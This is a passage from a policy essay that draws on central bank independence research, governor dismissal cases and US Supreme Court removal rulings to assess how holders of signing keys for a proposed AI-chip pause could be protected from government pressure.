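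The hump in the model is fragile too, because, as Romer pointed out, it depends on the assumption that inflation can't fall below zero. Without that assumption, the fall in inflation in the example is r/(1 − w), which keeps growing as checks get stronger. He thinks it is safer to predict that, among countries that start with the same inflation, a new law should do more where the rule of law is stronger. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage had already compared countries and found that introducing central bank independence went with higher inflation unless checks and balances were strong enough to stop a government from reversing it.

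In 1995, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, Zimbabwe gave its central bank control of its own budget and made low inflation the bank's only objective, but the law had almost no political support. A few years later, President Robert Mugabe had run out of other ways to pay the army and his main supporters, and he turned to hyperinflation. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that reforms work less well when outsiders impose them. If so, a treaty that requires its members to pass a particular kind of law may have the same problem.

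### Where the pressure goes instead

A law that does protect the central bank can push politicians toward other tools. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the seesaw effect, and Colombia is their main example. In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana, who had won a disputed election, told the central bank to give easy credit to favored firms. In the mid-1990s President Ernesto Samper needed support after revelations that he had received large sums from the Cali drug cartel. By then the central bank was independent, so he raised public wages and military spending instead. The central bank largely offset the effect on inflation by tightening credit, but taxpayers still had to pay for the spending.

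The pattern also appears in the wider data. In countries with medium constraints, government spending rose by about 1 percent of GDP soon after the reform and by about 5 percent in the long run. It did not rise significantly in strongly constrained countries, and in weakly constrained ones an increase appeared in only some versions of the test. The researchers say this result is less robust than the one for inflation, and they found no effect on government deficits. In their model, a successful reform can leave everyone worse off, including the lobby, if the second tool harms citizens more than inflation does.

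The seesaw effect suggests, though only by analogy, that protecting the holders of compute keys would shift political pressure elsewhere. A government that can't get a signature could lobby for a narrower definition of "industrial" hardware, so that its newest data centers fall outside the lock. It could also press for softer pause conditions before anyone needs to apply them, or try to get its own people appointed as signers. Each of these happens earlier and attracts less attention than bullying a signer during a pause. A test of whether a key holder's protections work would therefore have to cover every route to running chips, including those that don't involve the key holder.

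### What a key holder could expect from its statute

Central bank laws made little difference in well-governed countries partly because inflation there was already low. A key holder in such a country would still need a strong law, because no country has a habit of pausing its AI industry, and even the best-governed host would start out fully tempted to override the key holder. Romer's prediction is the better guide here, and it implies that the same statute should protect a key holder more in a state whose leaders obey the courts. A treaty can copy a statute's clauses from one country to another, but it can't make leaders equally willing to obey the courts.

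The evidence is weaker on which clauses to write. In rich countries, limits on lending to the government were associated with better results, but rules about the governor were not. This might mean that restricting what a government can get from an independent body is more effective than protecting the people who run it. Buterin's requirement that one signature unlock every machine is a restriction of that kind, because it prevents a key holder from favoring its own government. But the finding is shaky. The two teams of coders disagreed about this part of the law, and rules on dismissal might show no effect in rich countries simply because governments there rarely try to dismiss a governor.

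A key holder would also be new and have no track record. The closest parallel is the central banks that former communist countries set up in the 1990s. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti (2001), in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, scored the legal independence of 26 of them. These countries were replacing planning with markets at the same time, so it is very hard to separate the effect of a new central bank from everything else. Acemoglu and colleagues left them out of their sample for that reason.

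The states hosting the key holders would probably differ in how far the law binds their leaders, and how much that matters depends on the signing threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government pressing its key holder hard would succeed 10 percent of the time in the first state, 30 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third, independently of one another. If all three governments wanted to end a pause early, their chance of success under a 3-of-3 threshold would be about 2 percent, because every key holder would have to give in. If they all wanted to stop the chips without good reason, their chance would be about 81 percent, because only one key holder would have to give in. Under a 2-of-3 threshold, the chance would be about 27 percent in either case.

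These figures assume that all three governments want the same thing, but it is more likely that only one would want a wrongful stop. If only the third state's government wanted one, the chance of a wrongful stop would still be 70 percent under 3 of 3, but under 2 of 3 that government could not cause one alone. Moving the third key holder to a state like the first would cut the 70 percent to 10 percent.

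## Do fixed terms and limits on dismissal keep central bankers in office?

Fixed terms and limits on dismissal protect central bank governors from governments that obey the law, but they often fail when a government is determined to remove a governor. Turkey's president removed three governors in under two years. Argentina's president removed one in about a month, even though a judge had reinstated him. Latvia's authorities suspended their governor in 2018, and he got his job back only because a court outside the country could overrule them.

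### How many seats can one government fill?

A long term protects officials by outlasting the government that wants to replace them. If governments last four years, a new government has about a four in five chance of seeing a governor's five-year term end while it is in power, and a one in two chance if the term is eight years. The average term is five years, according to *Governance 2025*, a set of survey results from the trade publication Central Banking. The survey also found that somebody has the power to dismiss most governors before their terms end.

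Staggered terms protect a board in a similar way. If terms end at regular intervals, the share of seats a government fills is its years in power divided by the length of a term. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so one term ends every two years. A president who serves four years fills 7 × 4 ÷ 14 = 2 seats and needs a second term to fill a majority. If all seven terms ended on the same day, one president in three or four would appoint the whole board.

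The table does the same arithmetic for other designs. It assumes that one government makes every appointment and that nobody leaves early.

| Design | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years | Longest wait for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seats, 14-year terms (the Federal Reserve's board) | 2 | 4 | 8 years |
| 6 seats, 8-year terms (the size and term of the ECB's board) | 3 | 6 | 5 years 4 months |
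| 5 seats, 3-year terms | 5 | 5 | 1 year 10 months |

Central bankers do leave early, and few Federal Reserve governors stay for a full fourteen-year term. By mid-2014, President Obama had appointed every serving governor, although only three terms had expired since he took office.

The ECB is better protected than the table suggests, because no single government makes the appointments. The leaders of the member states jointly choose the six members of its Executive Board. These six sit on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, with the governors of the 21 national central banks in the euro area. A national government normally picks only its own country's governor, who holds one of the 27 seats.

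Smits (2020), in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, sets out the rules on dismissal. A national governor must have a term of at least five years and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for doing the job. The same two grounds apply to Executive Board members, but only the EU's Court of Justice can force them to retire, and only if the Executive Board or the Governing Council asks it to.

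A government can get rid of an official on a renewable term by letting the term expire. For two decades India had given every governor of its central bank a two-year extension after the first three years. In 2016 Raghuram Rajan left after three years without being dismissed, following weeks of public attacks. The ECB's board members can't be reappointed, so governments can't remove them this way, but the members still have to think about their next job. A signer's best offers might come from AI companies, so a ban on working for those companies for some years after the term would probably matter as much as a ban on reappointment.

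### What governor turnover shows

One way to test whether these rules work is to count how often governors change. Cukierman and colleagues calculated turnover rates by dividing the number of changes by the number of years. They put the threshold for concern between 0.2 and 0.25, or a new governor every four to five years, because a governor who is replaced as often as the government probably depends on it. Argentina's rate was 0.93, or a new governor about every thirteen months.

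The turnover rate of governors was a better guide to inflation than the legal score in developing countries, but it is a flawed measure. A low rate may mean only that the governor does as the government says. Inflation can also cause turnover. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (Dreher, de Haan and Sturm, 2007) studied 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high. After allowing for this, it found no statistically significant link between turnover and inflation across countries. *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010) looked only at governors who left before their legal term was over. It found that political instability, elections and a larger amount of private credit relative to the size of the economy made an early departure more likely.

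The turnover rate also doesn't distinguish retirements from purges. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) tried to do so in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*. They read the news coverage of 132 changes of governor in 28 countries between 2000 and 2024 and classed 50 as politically motivated, including Rajan's departure. They classed the 2012 resignation of Switzerland's governor as routine because it followed a scandal over his wife's currency trading, not a dispute about policy.

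| | Politically motivated changes | Routine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing governor's average time in office | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Turnover rate this implies | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| New governors who came mainly from central banking | 32% | 56% |
| New governors who had belonged to a political party | 50% | 18% |

The two implied rates fall on either side of Cukierman's danger line, so the line seems to have been a reasonable guess. Politically motivated changes made up 48 percent of all changes of governor in emerging markets and 13 percent in advanced economies. Eleven countries had none, and in four countries they made up at least three quarters of all changes. A country's share of politically motivated changes had almost no connection to how independent its central bank was in law.

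Replacing a governor tends to give a government what it wants, at least for a while. Bolhuis and colleagues found that short-term interest rates fell and growth and inflation rose in the two years after politically motivated changes of governor, although the estimates are quite imprecise. Professional forecasters also expected these governors to react less to inflation. For each additional percentage point of inflation they forecast, they expected interest rates to be about 0.73 points higher under a routinely appointed governor, but only about 0.49 points higher under a politically appointed one.

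The choice of successor seems to matter more than the dismissal. Long-term inflation expectations rose by about 1 percentage point when the new governor favored unorthodox policies, such as helping to finance the government, and hardly moved when the new governor was conventional. This comparison is a little suspect because the researchers used press coverage from a governor's whole term to decide who was unorthodox, so bad results may have influenced the label. But they also cite Vasso Ioannidou and colleagues, who found that reforms giving central banks more operational independence went together with more political appointments. A government that can no longer give the governor orders has more reason to appoint someone who will do what it wants without being told.

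### Turkey and Argentina

Turkey's central bank law used to give governors five-year terms and allow dismissal only on narrow grounds. In July 2018, when the country moved to an executive presidency, new decrees gave President Erdoğan much more control over senior appointments. A year later he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24 percent, and told members of his party that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut it. Çetinkaya's deputy, Murat Uysal, took over and cut the rate to 8.25 percent by May 2020. Erdoğan dismissed him that November, after the lira had lost much of its value. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, lasted less than five months. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after he raised the rate to 19 percent.

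Ağbal's successor cut the interest rate to 14 percent by the end of 2021, when official inflation was 36 percent. Inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. No court reinstated any of the three governors. Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the 2018 changes, but only in June 2024.

Argentine law gave the president of the central bank a six-year term. The country's president could dismiss him only for misconduct or breach of duty, after hearing the advice of a committee of Congress. In December 2009 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner ordered the bank to hand over $6.6 billion of its reserves to pay government debt. The bank's president, Martín Redrado, held back the money. She dismissed him by decree on January 7, 2010, without waiting for the committee's advice.

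A judge reinstated Redrado the next day and also froze the reserves. Two weeks later, an appeals court kept the freeze in place but left the question of his job to the committee, and police stopped him from entering the building. He resigned on January 29. The committee then advised removing him, and in March, under his successor, the government issued a new decree and got the reserves. Redrado's term would have ended that September. The law made the government go through a few weeks of procedure but didn't stop it from getting the reserves.

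### Latvia and the court in Luxembourg

On February 19, 2018, Latvia's Anti-Corruption Office barred Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, from doing his job and from leaving the country without permission. It suspected him of taking a bribe to help a commercial bank. He appealed, and a court in Riga rejected the appeal within four days.

Because Latvia belongs to the EU, Rimšēvičs could also challenge the decision directly at the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The EU treaties give this right to a governor who loses office and to the ECB's Governing Council. Both used it, for the first time in the 25 years since the treaties created it. Latvia replied that the office had merely suspended him during an investigation, and that only parliament could dismiss him.

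The court rejected this argument in February 2019. As Smits explains, it reasoned that a state could otherwise get around the rule by imposing one temporary ban after another. Latvian law allowed the ban to last 22 months, which could have taken it to the end of Rimšēvičs's term. Latvia had also indicated that it might lift the ban depending on how he behaved, which the court saw as a form of pressure in itself.

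The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that suspending a governor is sometimes necessary to protect an investigation, but it required enough evidence of serious misconduct. According to the court's press release, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), Latvia supplied no such evidence, even after the court's president asked for the documents at the hearing.

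The court also took the unusual step of annulling the ban itself, because the judges didn't want the result to depend on the national authorities. Its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had recommended only a declaration that Latvia had broken the rules, which would have left Latvia to lift the ban. Even the ECB had asked for nothing more. Rimšēvičs went back to work and served until his term ended that December.

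At the end of 2023, a Latvian court sentenced him to six years in prison for bribery, according to the Latvian news report *Spriedums paliek nemainīgs* (Jauns.lv). Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the sentence on September 1, 2026, and that he denies the charges. The Luxembourg court had left the question of guilt to the Latvian courts, so his conviction doesn't show that its ruling was a mistake. But the case does show that a rule shielding officials from false accusations will sometimes put a guilty one back in office for a while.

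### Who should appoint and remove signers?

Nobody has tested such rules on key holders, but these cases suggest that for them the length of the term matters less than who controls the appointments, who can dismiss a signer, and whether a court outside the host state can reverse a dismissal.

Appointments are probably the first thing to get right. If the host government chose all the signers, it could pick people who agree with it and never need to dismiss anyone. One alternative, modeled on the ECB's Governing Council, is for several states to choose one signer each, with no state choosing a majority. The signers' terms should also be long compared with a pause of one to two years. Under the Federal Reserve's schedule, only one of seven seats would normally come up for appointment in that time.

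*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent body of five to seven people to judge what AI companies publish about who within the company can stop a dangerous project. It would not hold keys and could not stop anything itself. Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one of them.

Removal by peers would make it much harder for a government to dismiss a single stubborn signer, because in a body of five, three of the other four would have to agree. But a government that had won over three members would already have a majority and wouldn't need to dismiss anyone. With three-year terms, it might not need to win anyone over either. If it controlled the appointments and the terms were staggered, it would fill three of the five seats in under two years, possibly before a long pause was over. The proposal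 doesn't say who would appoint the members. Three years looks too short a term for a body that holds a key, though it may be enough for one that publishes opinions.

Peers can also be too loyal. The ECB, like Rimšēvičs, went to court over his removal, and it argued that Latvia should not have removed him without a conviction. Colleagues who want to protect their institution may be slow to act against a signer who takes bribes, and a corrupt signer could do great harm. The rule for the ECB's Executive Board seems better for key holders, because colleagues can start the process but a court decides. A vague ground for dismissal would still give the court wide discretion. The dispute over President Trump's attempt in 2025 to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, has centered on the meaning of "for cause."

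Court delays would matter even more for a key holder than for a central bank. The Luxembourg court took just over a year to rule on the Latvian ban, and a key holder would have made 53 weekly decisions in that time. A government that dismissed a signer at the start of a one-year pause could lose the case and still get the signatures it wanted. After five months, the court did temporarily order Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name a substitute to attend the ECB's meetings. States could build on this by agreeing in advance that a suspended signer's place goes to a substitute whom the key holder chose earlier, and that no dismissal takes effect until the outside court has ruled. Substitutes would also keep the key holder able to sign under a 3 of 3 threshold, where a government could otherwise stop the chips by suspending so many signers that the rest could not make a decision.

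The outside court would need the power to reinstate people, not just compensate them. In 2002 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. An international labor tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he had already been replaced. The International Court of Justice couldn't currently fill this role, because only states can bring cases there. A treaty on compute keys would have to let the signer sue, and preferably the other two key holders as well, since the ECB's right to sue helped make the Latvian case about more than the governor's job.

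Even a well-designed court depends on the host state to obey its rulings. Latvia complied with the judgment, and as a member of the EU and the euro area it had strong reasons to. Turkey has refused to release the philanthropist Osman Kavala, although the European Court of Human Rights ordered it to in 2019. Choosing the host state carefully would therefore protect signers more than adding another clause to their contracts.

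A court also can't undo everything that happens while a case is running. In Argentina, police controlled the door of the central bank for only a few days before Redrado gave up. If police controlled a key holder's building, technicians might be able to copy or use the key, and a court order reinstating the signers wouldn't make the key secret again. Splitting the key among signers in several countries would be safer, because no government could get all the parts it needed by taking over one building.

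## Could US law protect a compute key holder as it protects the Federal Reserve?

US law would probably not protect a new agency holding a compute key as it protects the Federal Reserve. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't stop the president from dismissing regulators who exercise executive power. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because the country had independent national banks in its earliest years. An agency that decides whether AI chips may run would look much more like a regulator than a bank, and nothing like it existed in the 1790s.

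### The end of Humphrey's Executor

The US Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. It has rules for appointing officials but, apart from impeachment, none for dismissing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't require a president to get the Senate's consent before firing an executive officer.

Nine years later the Court allowed a large exception. President Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without giving any of the reasons the law required. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt because the commission's work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive. For the next ninety years the ruling was the main legal support for agencies whose members a president could remove only for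 cause.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, but six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her.

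Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the founders considered a ruling council but chose one president so that voters would know whom to blame. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to enforce the law, and can take responsibility for them only if free to dismiss them. In the majority's view, the FTC's members are such subordinates because the commission writes binding rules under more than 80 statutes and collects billions of dollars in penalties. The majority concluded that *Humphrey's Executor* had taken too narrow a view of the commission's work, and overruled what was left of that decision.

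According to Ballotpedia, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the other two liberal justices, answered that the Constitution's text and history, long political practice and the Court's precedents all allow Congress to limit the grounds for removing commissioners. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of picking the historical evidence that suited him. A later Court might agree with these critics, but a law written now to protect a key holder would have to satisfy the six-justice majority.

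Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the ruling doesn't directly address lower-ranking officers and civil servants, though it could be used to argue that the president may fire them too. The majority also left open how the ruling applies to specialist courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges don't have life tenure as ordinary federal judges do. Even so, Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the ruling's language is "exceptionally broad".

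### What Cook won

Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. In August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, accused her of mortgage fraud. In June 2021 she had signed a mortgage agreement promising to make a house in Michigan her principal residence for a year, and two weeks later she signed another with the same promise about a property in Georgia. Lenders often charge less for a loan on a main home. Trump called for her to resign within half an hour of Pulte's announcement, and on August 25 he became the first president to try to fire a Federal Reserve governor when he sent her a letter of dismissal.

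Cook denies committing fraud. She sued, and fifteen days after the letter a trial judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her keep working. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. By five votes to four the Court refused, and it settled several questions about the words "for cause":

| Question | The administration's position | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court review the president's finding of cause? | No, the decision belongs to the president alone | Yes |
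| What counts as cause? | Any concern about conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not mere policy disagreement | A substantial reason, which depends partly on how serious the conduct was and how closely it relates to the job |
| Does a governor get a chance to respond first? | The statute doesn't require it, and Trump's social media post was enough anyway | Yes, with an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline |
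| Can a governor stay in office while suing? | No, a court can at most award back pay later | Yes, if the governor meets the usual tests for a temporary court order |

Cook didn't win on every point. She argued that "cause" covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, which would have excluded anything she did in 2021, before she became a governor. The majority found this too strict, so conduct before taking office can count. It didn't fully define "cause" or decide whether her mortgages met the standard, and the court record didn't include the mortgage documents.

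The majority's reason for setting a substantial threshold would also apply to signers. Roberts wrote that if any past misstep were enough for removal, a president could always find a pretext, and a governor would know this when deciding how to vote. The protection therefore has to work before anyone is fired. A signer with mistakes on a tax return might sign during a soft pause to keep them out of the news.

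The right to stay in office during the lawsuit matters at least as much, because a court case can outlast a pause. Cook has kept her seat for more than a year since Trump's letter, longer than the shortest pause Buterin proposes.

### Why the Federal Reserve is an exception

The administration had not argued that the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent. The majority answered him by tracing the Federal Reserve back to the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, and the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Private shareholders chose most of the directors. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors and could remove only those five. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the First Bank, thought people would not trust a bank under government direction, because they would suspect the government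 of using it to meet passing needs. The majority concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference, and that the Federal Reserve continues the practice in a more complicated economy.

Thomas found the comparison unconvincing because the early banks were companies with no government powers. They didn't officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, whereas the Federal Reserve's board can fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. He also pointed out that the people who planned the Federal Reserve modeled it on Germany's Reichsbank and ridiculed the American tradition.

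Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have decided whether the Federal Reserve's protection was valid when neither side had raised the question, and she did not say it was invalid. She agreed with Thomas that the differences between the Federal Reserve and the early banks were larger than the majority admitted, citing two articles on this point, including *The Unitary Executive and the Federal Reserve* (2026) by Columbia law professor Lev Menand. She also asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, the other two dissenters, would have ruled for Trump on the narrower grounds that the trial judge had used.

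The doubts about the history make the exception look fragile and make it hard to extend. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, gave a practical reason for protecting the Federal Reserve, which was that even temporary uncertainty about its status could cause turmoil in the world economy. A key holder might eventually benefit from a similar argument, but only after companies and governments had relied on it for years, and a lawsuit would probably come much sooner.

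The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. It suggests that the Court might look for a founding-era counterpart when considering other bodies.

### Trump tries again

The majority noted that its decision didn't prevent Trump from trying again, with proper notice, to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook. He promised "appropriate action immediately", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. The effort resumed with a letter in August 2026. The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that on October 7 he set up a committee to investigate the allegations and recommend whether to fire her. It is called a "committee of inquiry", like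 the one President Taft used more than a century ago to decide whether he had cause to fire two customs officials. Roberts had cited Taft's committee in his opinion as an example of more process than the law requires.

All three members of the new committee owe their government posts to Trump: Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who leads the agency that enforces employment discrimination law; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. The White House first wanted to hold the hearing on November 6, but that day both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). On November 17, Cook's lawyer said she would not take part in the hearing, by then expected on December 14. He called the committee "a façade" for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles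 Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*.

The administration argues that signing two promises to live mainly in different places would be a serious matter for anyone who regulates banks, and that Cook is now getting the notice and hearing she went to court for. It has warned her that the committee may hold her absence against her. Cook argues that the fraud allegation is an excuse, and that Trump wants her gone because he wants lower interest rates.

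Cook's objection to the committee might not be enough to overturn a second dismissal, because the Court required a chance to respond, possibly only in writing, and did not require a neutral panel. But the committee's composition could help her show that the stated reason is a pretext, which the Court told judges to look for. If Trump fires her again, judges will have to decide whether the mortgages amount to cause and whether she stays in office while the case proceeds.

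As soon as a government wants to remove a key holder, someone will probably search that person's past. The states that appoint key holders could examine their finances beforehand and agree that nothing disclosed then can later count as cause for removal. This protection would not, and should not, cover anything a key holder concealed.

Congress could also settle in advance many of the questions Cook had to litigate. Thomas objected that the Federal Reserve Act doesn't mention a hearing and gives a dismissed governor no right to sue. A law for a key holder could list the grounds for removal, describe the hearing, and let a dismissed signer sue and stay in office until the case ends. But even a well-drafted law would be invalid if the Constitution forbids protecting the signers at all.

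### Would a key holder exercise executive power?

No court has considered a key holder, so this section analyzes how the justices' reasoning might apply. Barrett quoted the test from *Slaughter*, under which an agency that carries out "a congressional mandate against private parties" exercises executive power, with "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." A US key holder that withheld its authorization signature under an act of Congress would be shutting down privately owned data centers, which seems to fit the test easily.

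A court could call a key holder's work executive even though one signature covers every machine and so doesn't enforce anything against anyone in particular. The majority gave the FTC's power to write general rules as one reason for calling its work executive, and those rules don't single out companies either.

Early American history doesn't help the key holder much. In June 1794 Congress authorized President Washington to stop ships from leaving American ports when Congress wasn't in session, if he thought public safety required it. An embargo was about as close as the founding generation came to a soft pause, since it temporarily halted a whole industry to avoid a danger. Congress gave that decision to the president rather than to an independent board.

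The lock would also cover military computers, and the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. A board that could switch them off against the president's wishes would therefore be in a weaker legal position than the FTC.

If Congress can't protect the signers from dismissal, the president in effect holds the American key. Under a 3 of 3 threshold, the president alone could then stop the world's industrial AI chips.

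### Four ways around the problem

One option is to give the key to the Federal Reserve, which already has the protection and sets its own budget. But the Supreme Court majority in *Cook* cautioned in a footnote that it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Congress could argue that an AI catastrophe would ruin the economy, but the same argument would justify giving the Federal Reserve control of nuclear weapons. The move could also harm the Federal Reserve. A president who disliked a pause would have a new reason to want control of the board that helps to set interest rates, and lawsuits might reopen the question of its protection.

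The Federal Reserve could more plausibly act as a custodian that stores the key and signs every week unless another body orders it to stop. This role might not count as a regulatory power, since the Federal Reserve would make no decisions. The Federal Reserve would protect the key against theft or seizure better than a new agency could, but the body with the power to order a stop would still need its own protection.

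The First and Second Banks were largely private, which makes a private organization look more promising, but calling a body private isn't enough. In 2002 Congress set up a nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to supervise the auditors of listed companies. Only the commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for cause, and the commissioners were themselves thought to have for-cause protection. Both sides in the case that followed agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down this double protection.

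A key holder that is really private would face a different rule, which limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy program because a federal agency kept the final say. If an agency had the final say over a private key holder, the president could control the key by firing the agency's leaders.

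The rule would not apply to a private arrangement made without Congress. Thomas pointed out that Hamilton defended the First Bank on the ground that its powers concerned only its own property. Chipmakers could likewise sell locked chips under a contract in which the buyer accepts that a private foundation must sign each week. The foundation would then exercise no government power, and the president would have nobody to dismiss. But chipmakers would have to agree, and Nvidia opposes kill switches. Any maker of unlocked chips would also have an advantage over those who agreed. A voluntary lock might work if large buyers or insurers insisted on it, but it's hard to see why they would without a law.

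Federal judges are another possibility, since they serve for life and Congress can remove them only by impeachment. Eleven of them, chosen by the chief justice, already sit on a special court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents. A similar court could decide whether the agreed conditions for a pause had been met, and a clerk could hold the key and follow its rulings. But judges act only when somebody brings them a case. If only the government could bring one, a president who didn't want a pause would never do so. Congress could let the other two key holders bring the case, but the Constitution might not allow this, because people who sue in federal court normally must show an injury of their own.

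The fourth option, an international body, seems the strongest. The president's power to dismiss covers people who exercise the executive power of the United States, and officials of an international organization normally don't. US law would only have to require that chips sold in the country carry the lock. This is close to what Buterin originally proposed.

Opponents could still argue that Congress had given foreigners power over American companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, as binding US law. It thought this would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body. The chip lock has an advantage here, because a pause wouldn't need an American court or official to enforce it. The chips would stop when the signature failed to arrive,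 and an American judge couldn't easily order a body in, say, Geneva to publish one.

Opponents would therefore do better to challenge the law requiring the lock early, before many chips had one. A court could let manufacturers leave the lock out of new chips, and the number of locked chips would then fall as old ones wore out. The president might also be able to withdraw from the treaty, although that alone would not make the international body sign. The legal risk is probably greatest in the first few years, before enough locked chips are in use for a pause to work.

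### If the United States hosts one anyway

The US government might refuse to accept a lock unless one of the three keys was American. In that case Congress would have to rely on protections that don't limit the president's power to dismiss, and a quorum rule could be one of them. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, only two members remained. The board needs three to decide cases, so it could not decide any for most of that year. If a US key holder had five signers and the law required four to approve each signature, a president who fired two for refusing would be left with three, too few to sign. To end the pause he would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement, unless the law let him appoint acting signers.

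If all three signatures are required, the same rule would let a president stop the chips by firing two signers and leaving their posts empty, so the rule seems safe only if two of the three are enough.

Congress would also need to decide what happens if a court strikes down the signers' protection from removal. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* points out that the majority in *Slaughter* didn't decide whether the FTC can keep its powers if its members lose that protection. If a key holder lost its protection but kept its powers, the president would gain control of a working key. Congress could make the American key expire along with the protection. Under a 3-of-3 rule, manufacturers would then have to build the chips from the start to accept signatures from the remaining two key holders, or a single court ruling would stop every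 chip.

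## How do governments press central banks without dismissing anyone, and what resists it?

Governments have at least five ways to press a central bank without dismissing anyone: private persuasion, public attacks, the choice of successors, control of the budget, and criminal investigation. Courts, legislatures, investors, voters and other central banks sometimes resist. Many of these defenders want something the central bank provides, usually stable prices. A key holder that stopped AI chips from running would probably have fewer such defenders.

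Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, counted how often governments press central banks. She used regular country reports by two business-intelligence firms, which aim to give every economy equal attention, according to Econbrowser's *Political Pressure on Central Banks*. For 118 central banks and every quarter from 2010 to 2018, she recorded whether the reports described political pressure and whether the bank seemed to be resisting or giving in. In an average year, about 10 percent of the banks came under pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal independence came under pressure too. Pressure was more likely where the government was left-wing or nationalist, or faced few checks and weak electoral competition.

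Binder also found that pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation, though a government that faces few checks might cause both. Her 10 percent figure is probably too low, because analysts can't report conversations they never hear about. A threat that works may also leave the law unchanged. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, which draws on more than 9,000 analyst reports, bases its model on theories of how states threaten each other in a crisis. The model predicts that populist leaders will often subdue a central bank without changing its legal status.

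### Nixon and Burns

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, studied private contacts between presidents and Federal Reserve officials by searching the minute-by-minute logs that White House staff keep of the president's day. He found more than 800 meetings and calls from 1933 to 2016. They lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92 percent involved the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

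A president may call the chair for advice, so a contact isn't necessarily pressure. Drechsel therefore built his estimate on an episode in which the motive seems clear. Nixon believed tight money had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and adviser, chair of the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in he joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped that "he will conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed." In the second half of 1971, with the next election a year away, they had 34 contacts. Burns wrote in his diary that Nixon would "do anything to be reelected." Nixon also started a smear campaign claiming that Burns wanted a higher salary.

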